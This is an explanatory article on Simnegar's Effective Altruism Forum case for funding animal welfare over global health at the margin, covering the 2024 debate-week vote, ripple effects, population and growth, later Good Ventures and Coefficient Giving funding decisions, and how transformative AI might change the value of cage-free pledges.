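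Simnegar contributed a post now called *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (2024), where AW and GH stand for animal welfare and global health. It defends a weaker claim than the 2023 post, in which Simnegar had asked for most of a foundation's neartermist budget. The new claim concerns only the next $100 million, which Simnegar noted in the comments is about 0.02% of what Americans give to charity in a year. Someone who rejects the factor of 1,000 can still accept this claim, and Simnegar pointed out that Shulman and McDoodles both still favoured animals at the margin.

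In replying to one voter, Simnegar made the comparison without welfare ranges. The $5,000 that saves a life through the Against Malaria Foundation could instead buy between 45,000 and 600,000 hen-years outside cages, using Šimčikas's range of 9 to 120 hen-years per dollar. At a year and a half per hen, the choice is between saving one human life and keeping 30,000 to 400,000 hens out of cages. This is easier to picture than a multiple, but it doesn't show how much each hen gains. Simnegar told another voter that even a welfare range of 0.001 would leave the campaigns on the order of ten times as good as GiveWell's charities. That argument is weaker, because cutting the welfare range from 0.332 to 0.001 divides the multiple by 332, which reduces it from 1,000 to about 3.

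The week ended with 564 votes and a mean of 0.70. About 15% of voters voted below 0.3, including 19 at 0. The 146 who explained their votes in comments averaged 0.72.

The voters chose to take a public position on one movement's website, so the mean cannot represent that movement, let alone donors in general. One commenter suggested that people working on animals had more reason to post during the week, because their field was short of money and relied more on effective altruist donors. Another feared that supporters of global health felt too intimidated to speak up.

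A strong vote for animals could also mean different things. In *What are the strongest arguments for the side you voted against*, Howard (2024) explained that such a vote meant only that moving some money looked good at the margin. A commenter posting as abrahamrowe voted strongly for animals because the money could last for years, but would have strongly disagreed if groups had to spend it within two years. abrahamrowe thought the groups were not doing a good job of handling the roughly $200 million they already received.

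Simnegar cited the vote while it was still open, along with several surveys, as evidence of a large gap between the community and Open Philanthropy. The result suggests that active Forum users wanted more money for animals, but it isn't evidence that they wanted animals to get most of the budget, since nobody voted on that.

### Ripple effects

A comparison based on suffering leaves out what a saved person goes on to do for others. The philosopher Richard Chappell raised this point during the debate week in *Seeking Ripple Effects* (2024). He accepted that animal work clearly reduces more suffering, but argued that if almost all the value at stake lies in the far future, a donor should look for help whose benefits keep spreading. A healthy person in a reasonably functional society benefits other people, and some of those benefits compound, as economic growth does, whereas a hen spared from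 a cage passes no benefits on to others.

Chappell's conclusion was less favourable to global health than this suggests. He distinguished between reducing suffering, reliably building up humanity's capacities, and backing long shots with very large potential benefits. He thought global health was better for building capacities, but gave animal welfare the edge on long shots. Lab-grown meat, for instance, might make people more humane shortly before transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) locked their values in. He thought this unlikely but important enough to count, and saw a strong case for funding such work. He argued only that a donor who distrusts these speculations could reasonably choose global health.

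Simnegar replied that larger human populations and economies are not obviously good once their effects on animals are considered. The number of farmed fish has grown nearly tenfold since 1990. The writer Brian Tomasik has estimated that each dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation prevents 10,000 years of invertebrate life, which is good or bad depending on whether those lives are worth living. Simnegar felt "rather clueless" about the long-run effects of saving human lives, and thought a reform such as humane slaughter, which hardly changes how many animals exist, was more robustly good.

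The post also says that climate change and land use have contributed to the loss of 69% of wildlife since 1970, which misstates the figure. A commenter, quoting Our World in Data, pointed out that 69% is the average decline across 31,821 studied populations between 1970 and 2018, not the share of animals lost. If a population of a million holds steady and another falls from 100 to 10, the average decline is 45%, although only 90 animals are gone. The commenter also cited researchers who argue that the index behind the figure exaggerates declines. Simnegar's doubts about ripple effects don't depend on the exact figure, but the post still has the original wording.

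The benefits of humane slaughter are also uncertain. Grilo recommended electrical stunning, which can make a fish unconscious in under a second, over killing it in ice slurry. A commenter named David replied that the shock might be excruciating and the cold numbing. Others doubted that a split-second shock could be worse than a slow death, which seems right if fish feel pain at all. But the thousandfold estimate is about cage-free campaigns, so a robust case for humane slaughter does not necessarily support it.

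Simnegar is more persuasive in arguing that even if ripple effects are good, malaria nets are an unlikely way to maximise them. It would be surprising if the charities that GiveWell picks for their cheap, immediate benefits also did the most for the distant future. Simnegar quoted Rohin Shah's view that a funder seeking ripple effects would choose people by their ability to contribute later, which probably means dropping programmes for the extremely poor. It would also spend more on education. It would start paying to raise birth rates if it wanted a larger population, or stop focusing on infant deaths if it didn't.

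Commenters raised a similar objection to Chappell. He answered that broad help to people is more dependable than targeted long shots, and that it is hard to sustain the population by other means. But he admitted that he was relying on a vague intuition that humans are "the ultimate resource", and that he knew of no research on which health charities have the best ripple effects. His argument is a reason to keep some money in global health, but without an estimate of the ripple effects, it cannot show that they outweigh even the lower multiples in favour of animals.

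### Population and economic growth

Grilo doubted that saving lives increases the population. In a 2020 paper, Wilde and colleagues found that births rose soon after a distribution of bed nets and fell a few years later. Chappell pointed out that the paper suggested women were having the same number of children, only earlier. Grilo then cited David Roodman's research, which implied that saving lives still increases the population, but that lower fertility offsets between a third and a half of the lives saved.

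Family-planning charities have the opposite effect. In June 2023, Simnegar commented under *Family Empowerment Media* (2023), a report on one such charity, that the charity's work was good or harmful depending on whether one accepted the "person-affecting view". On this view, the interests of people who might never exist do not count, so preventing a birth harms nobody.

Simnegar made the same argument about MSI, which provides contraception and abortion. MSI prevents about 502 unintended pregnancies for each mother's death it averts. If a fifth of those pregnancies would otherwise have added a person, about 100 people go unborn for each woman saved. Someone who values each of those lives as much as hers would have to be about 99% confident in the person-affecting view to think that MSI does good on balance. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out what control over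 pregnancy is worth to the women.

Simnegar advised donors not to split their money between life-saving and family-planning charities, because the effects offset each other. That is good advice for donors who care mainly about population, but someone who values a child's survival and a mother's choices for their own sake can sensibly support both.

The doubts about growth in Simnegar's October post drew its sharpest response. A commenter named Nick changed an upvote to a downvote because of that passage, which Nick found "pretty chilling". Nick argued that rich countries had caused climate change and mass animal suffering while growing rich, and that it was grossly unfair for them to deny poorer countries the same chance. Nick asked whether Simnegar would keep billions of people in poverty to spare animals.

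Simnegar answered that economic growth was obviously very good for people, and still bet that it was good overall, but with far more uncertainty. Simnegar argued that some amount of animal suffering would justify stalling growth. If every dollar of world GDP came with one person being tortured, for example, another dollar would not be worth having. Whether growth is good therefore depends on how much suffering comes with it, and Simnegar did not think it obvious that today's factory farming caused too little suffering to justify stalling growth.

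Nick denied that growth has to bring factory farming, since rich countries could make aid conditional on avoiding it or local movements could stop it, but conceded that both were unlikely. Nick also thought that anyone willing to hurt worse-off people for a cause should be willing to make large personal sacrifices for it.

The torture example shows that enough suffering could outweigh growth, but Simnegar didn't estimate how much suffering there is. His bet that growth is good overall matters more for the funding question. Anyone who makes that bet has to accept that global health work has some positive ripple effects, and must then argue that other projects produce them more cheaply.

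### Later funding decisions

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that working in so many fields had overextended its leaders, and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. A commenter under the Forum post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) listed wild animal welfare and all invertebrate work, including farmed shrimp, among the areas it was leaving. Grants in these areas had supported much of Rethink Priorities' recent work, according to a comment under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* (2024). The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain its insect work through 2026.

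Advocates had made some of their highest cost-effectiveness estimates for this kind of work. Grilo estimated that a project to stun shrimp before slaughter was 43,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, though only about 49 times using Rethink Priorities' pain weights. But Moskovitz wrote in Forum comments that every cause took some of his energy, and that nobody had yet convinced him to spend money on insects when it could help chickens, cows or pigs.

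Some readers wanted a fuller explanation. Simnegar, who had asked Open Philanthropy for more openness in 2023, defended Moskovitz. Simnegar wrote that few movements' main funders would spend hours answering critics, and that Moskovitz seemed worried that dishonest outsiders would quote him unfairly. Simnegar added that readers should be grateful Moskovitz was doing his best to explain himself within constraints they could not see. Another commenter thought that Simnegar had misread Moskovitz, and that Moskovitz mainly did not want to be responsible for work he did not endorse. Moskovitz then wrote that the attacks he had in mind came from effective altruists, so Simnegar's comment is more useful as a plea for courtesy than as an account of Moskovitz's motives.

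Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its growing work with other donors. Chief executive Alexander Berger reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%. He added that over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, and that nearly every fund would have a larger budget in 2026. Growth on this scale would make the gradual shift toward animal welfare that Simnegar proposes easier, since the share for animals could rise without any cut to funding for humans.

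It is harder to tell whether that share has risen. Berger gave the farm animal programme's results in numbers of animals. He said it had improved the lives of over 3 billion and projected another 10 billion over the next ten years if the reforms last. Commenters in the 2024 debate used old spending figures of about $100 million a year for 2021 and 2022.

Oehlsen had said Open Philanthropy would post any relevant research on the Forum. Eleven months later, Simnegar wrote that the details behind its estimates were still unknown. Berger discussed trade-offs between causes without giving any moral weights. He wrote that the organisation had historically tried to equalise returns within cause areas and "sometimes across" them, but did not say whether it now does so between animals and people.

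## What Simnegar has said about AI

Simnegar does not appear to have published a full account of how AI changes the case for animal welfare. The 2023 post includes a funding comparison, the 2024 post discusses AI briefly, and Simnegar has also written a handful of Forum comments on it, several of them undated.

### AI risk as a precedent

*Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* uses AI to answer the objection that a diversified funder should never give most of its budget to a controversial cause. By Simnegar's count, Open Philanthropy gave most of its longtermist funding in 2017, 2019 and 2021 to reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Thoughtful people disagreed about that risk, just as they disagree about whether animals matter. Simnegar had made the same comparison in a comment some months earlier.

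People who take AI risk seriously often rate it about ten times as pressing as other threats to humanity's survival, and Simnegar inferred that Open Philanthropy had considered this enough to give AI a majority of its funding for such threats. By this reasoning, a thousandfold lead for animal welfare should also justify a majority, even if the figure is disputed. The tenfold figure is only a loose fit for the table Simnegar cited to support it, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at 3 times that from pandemics and 100 times that from nuclear war or climate change. The table also compares only the size of the risks, and an extra dollar doesn't necessarily do more good when spent on a bigger risk.

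But the precedent doesn't depend on the factor of 1,000. Under Oehlsen's estimate, animals would lead by at most a factor of ten, and even that would be about as large as the lead Simnegar attributes to AI.

The comparison is weaker because the two budgets differ in the worldviews they serve. Pandemic prevention and AI safety both serve longtermism, so moving money from one to the other takes nothing from a rival worldview. The neartermist budget also serves a worldview that gives animals no weight, so spending most of that budget on animals would take some of that worldview's share. Disagreement about AI risk is also mostly factual, so a funder can multiply the benefit of a grant by the probability that the danger is real. The disagreement about hens is partly moral, and there is no agreed way to assign a probability to a moral view.

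A commenter argued that funding AI risk is less likely to put off other donors than funding animal welfare, because AI risk mostly concerns what could happen to people. Simnegar called this a good point and agreed that the analogy between the two was "crude". The concession weakens Simnegar's argument that Open Philanthropy could favour animals without losing influence, since its AI spending is poor evidence of how donors would react to spending on hens. It doesn't affect the narrower point that controversy alone had not stopped the foundation from concentrating its money.

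Shulman, by contrast, used the foundation's AI work to explain how it could pay for Rethink Priorities' research without adopting the figures. Open Philanthropy had sponsored a contest for arguments that could change its views on AI, and most of the winners gave reasons to treat AI as a lower priority. Shulman pointed out that this did not mean the judges had moved far in that direction.

### Why a longtermist argued about the near term

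In an undated comment replying to Grilo, Simnegar, a longtermist, defended the value of preventing human extinction. Simnegar understood Grilo to be arguing that the long-term future would be about equally valuable whether humans, an AI with different goals or another species from Earth controlled it. Simnegar objected that this seemed to deny the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goals. Simnegar added that even a successor species with good values would probably take millions of years to evolve, and that by then a vast amount of space would be permanently out of its reach. Simnegar thought avoiding this delay was enough to make preventing extinction astronomically valuable.

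The argument from delay doesn't apply to an AI takeover, because the AI could start expanding into space immediately. Simnegar's only argument for that case is the orthogonality thesis, which allows for an AI with bad goals but doesn't show that an AI would have them. The reply also assumes that humanity's future would be good. Simnegar's own doubts about how human population growth affects animals would be much greater for a civilisation spreading through space.

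If preventing extinction is worth so much, neither helping hens nor buying malaria nets is likely to be the best use of $100 million. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* therefore asks voters in the 2024 debate to compare animal welfare and global health within neartermism. Some of Simnegar's "fellow longtermists" had been debating which cause was better for the far future. Simnegar thought this would only lead them to compare longtermist projects that happened to resemble one cause or the other, when they would all privately prefer to fund the best longtermist work of any kind. Simnegar still saw good reasons to spend some money on the near term, including risk aversion and uncertainty about long-run effects.

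Limiting the question to neartermism makes it easier to answer, but also favors the case for animals, because one of the main arguments for global health is about its ripple effects. A commenter under the 2023 post objected that neartermism itself "seems very arbitrary", and suggested that Open Philanthropy treat global health as a dependable way to improve the long run. Simnegar answers some of this in separate arguments about ripple effects, but choosing a neartermist frame does not answer it.

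Simnegar also mentioned AI in a reply about the idea that we live in a computer simulation. In one scenario, the simulators may want to see what the world was like before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and will end the simulation when it arrives. There would then be no far future to protect, so reducing suffering now would take priority, which Simnegar thought would probably favour animals. The funding case does not depend on such ideas, which Simnegar called "super speculative". Simnegar also listed one that favours humans, in which only a few people in the simulation are conscious.

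### Minds larger than ours

Shulman did not prioritize moral weights in his own work because he expected the most important decisions that depend on them to come later, once AI had helped develop mature sciences of mind and philosophy.

Simnegar also thought some of those decisions would be about AI systems. The reasoning behind his two envelopes objection implies that a giant AI mind could have far more welfare than a human.

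Shulman imagined a single AI directing billions of robot bodies. He did not want to assign it only a millionth of the welfare the same robots would have if they ran separately. He thought even a tenth could lead to a moral catastrophe, because people might give the unpleasant work to the large mind and the pleasant work to tiny ones, and believe they had reduced suffering.

St. Jules replied that combining information doesn't necessarily reduce welfare. He argued that feelings in animals seem to arise only once or a few times, after the brain has done most of that combining. Designers could instead build an AI with many parts that each have feelings.

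Shulman concluded that in an impartial count of pleasure and pain, some larger or smaller kind of mind would outrank humans. This is awkward for anyone who defends global health funding on the ground that humans have bigger brains than hens, since the same reasoning could one day favour AI systems over humans. But funders still have to decide this year's budget before the science improves.

### How long pledges will matter

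AI matters to the comparison even within neartermism, because it could change the world while today's cage-free pledges are still taking effect. This is a main concern of Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West's *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (July 2025). Vaintrob and West mostly work on AI. They planned the review as a two-day project and described it as research notes with rough takes.

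They expected little about the world to be the same by 2035. A company's pledge helps hens only while the company exists, sells eggs and keeps its word, and they saw no obvious reason to expect the pledge's effects to outlast such a change. They advised advocates to heavily discount slow-acting conventional work, and suggested a simple rule of ignoring benefits that take more than ten years to arrive. They cited, as an example, an evaluation of the advocacy group Anima International's work in Poland, which gave a median of 37 years for how long companies' commitments stay relevant. A rough adjustment for AI reduced this to 9 years.

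The effect on Simnegar's multiple depends on the pledge duration assumed in the hen estimates, which Simnegar's post does not give. The table below is an original calculation that uses the Polish figure. It assumes that a pledge helps the same number of hens each year for 37 years, starting immediately, and that a child saved from malaria lives another 50 years. A ten-year cutoff then keeps 10/37, or 27%, of the benefit to hens. If the cutoff also applies to people, it keeps 10/50, or 20%, of the benefit to the child.

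| Starting multiple | Cutoff for hens only | Cutoff for hens and people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Simnegar) | 270 | 1,350 |
| 100 (titotal) | 27 | 135 |
| 60 (Duffy's report) | 16 | 81 |
| 35 (Rethink Priorities' calculator) | 9 | 47 |

The middle column fits a future in which AI makes today's egg farming obsolete but people live on. The last column fits one in which AI kills everyone after ten years, which cuts short the children's lives as well as the pledges. Short timelines therefore don't always count against animal welfare in this comparison, but the time companies take to comply does. If hens wait three years for better conditions, only seven of the first ten years count, and the 270 falls to about 190.

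In the comments under the review, Lewis Bollard, who leads Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, questioned whether the value of pledges should fall to zero. He described six futures for McDonald's cage-free policy by 2050. The policy would be irrelevant if no physical humans remain, food changes completely or people no longer want McDonald's. But it could still matter if McDonald's survives radical change, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or AGI never arrives. Bollard did not think these last three were unlikely enough to ignore.

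West answered that he was warning against assuming that McDonald's policy would keep its value, not predicting that the company would drop it. He wrote that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon pledges, and that a complete upheaval of the world order would give them a stronger reason to do so. Farmers might also find a method that is more profitable than cages, and possibly crueller. St. Jules added that people made rich by automation might pay for cage-free eggs anyway, in which case the policy would survive but the campaign would deserve little credit for the policy's later benefits.

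Commenters disagreed widely about the odds. Michael Dickens gave a 65% chance that no physical humans will be left, including a 50% chance that everyone dies, and a 15% chance that AGI never arrives. zdgroff thought it more likely than not that AGI's impact would either take over ten years or be less radical than many expect. If pledges have a 50% chance of surviving, the hens-only figure for a multiple of 1,000 is 635, halfway between 270 and 1,000. Bollard is right that this is far from zero, but the discount is substantial.

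Grilo preferred a discount of 3% a year, equivalent to counting about 33 years of benefits in full, because he expected AI to take longer. He agreed with the reviewers' advice for anyone who shared their timelines, and showed that it reduces the estimated benefit of some animal work much less than others. He estimated that equipment for stunning shrimp starts to help about 1.6 years after a donation. If the equipment would otherwise help for ten years, a cutoff ten years after the donation still leaves 84% of the benefit. A donor who expects rapid change therefore has a reason to prefer quick improvements to long pledges.

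### Animals in a world shaped by AI

Simnegar's most direct statement about AI and animals is in an undated comment about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who greatly influences the rationalist community around the site LessWrong. Simnegar blamed Yudkowsky for making rationalists less open to animal welfare through his confidence that animals don't matter. Rationalists influence the people who could steer transformative AI. If researchers learn to make AI reliably do what people want, Simnegar argued, it will be very important that the people steering it care about animals and want to use AI to help them.

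Vaintrob and West were less sure how much values would matter. Competition makes cruelty-free farms hard to run, however much farmers care, and similar pressures could shape what AI systems do. They thought it would probably be good for future AI to have animal-friendly values, but worried that fixed values could backfire. West's example was a declaration that grants every being a right not to have its genes modified in harmful ways. An AI that enforced such a right forever might prevent people from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain. That risk is smaller for Simnegar's proposal, which is about the people in charge, who could still change their minds.

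In a comment under the review on 10 July 2025, Simnegar described plans to give most of that year's donations to AI for Animals, a group that builds a movement around these questions. Simnegar asked whether the reviewers preferred movement-building to work such as AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare. Simnegar also asked how advocates should divide resources between influencing a transformed world and making sure that AI shares human values today.

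West did not feel qualified to answer, but said the questions had made him realise that the review focused on preventing harm and might be a poor guide for someone hoping to create very good lives for animals. The review had advised against building a mass movement on AI and animals, but supported flexible groups that could act when better opportunities appeared. Constance Li of AI for Animals replied to "Ariel" that the group was becoming Sentient Futures, and that building a network able to act quickly was "a fairly good bet". In the comment, Simnegar did not explain the choice or estimate how much good the donations would do compared with cage-free campaigns.
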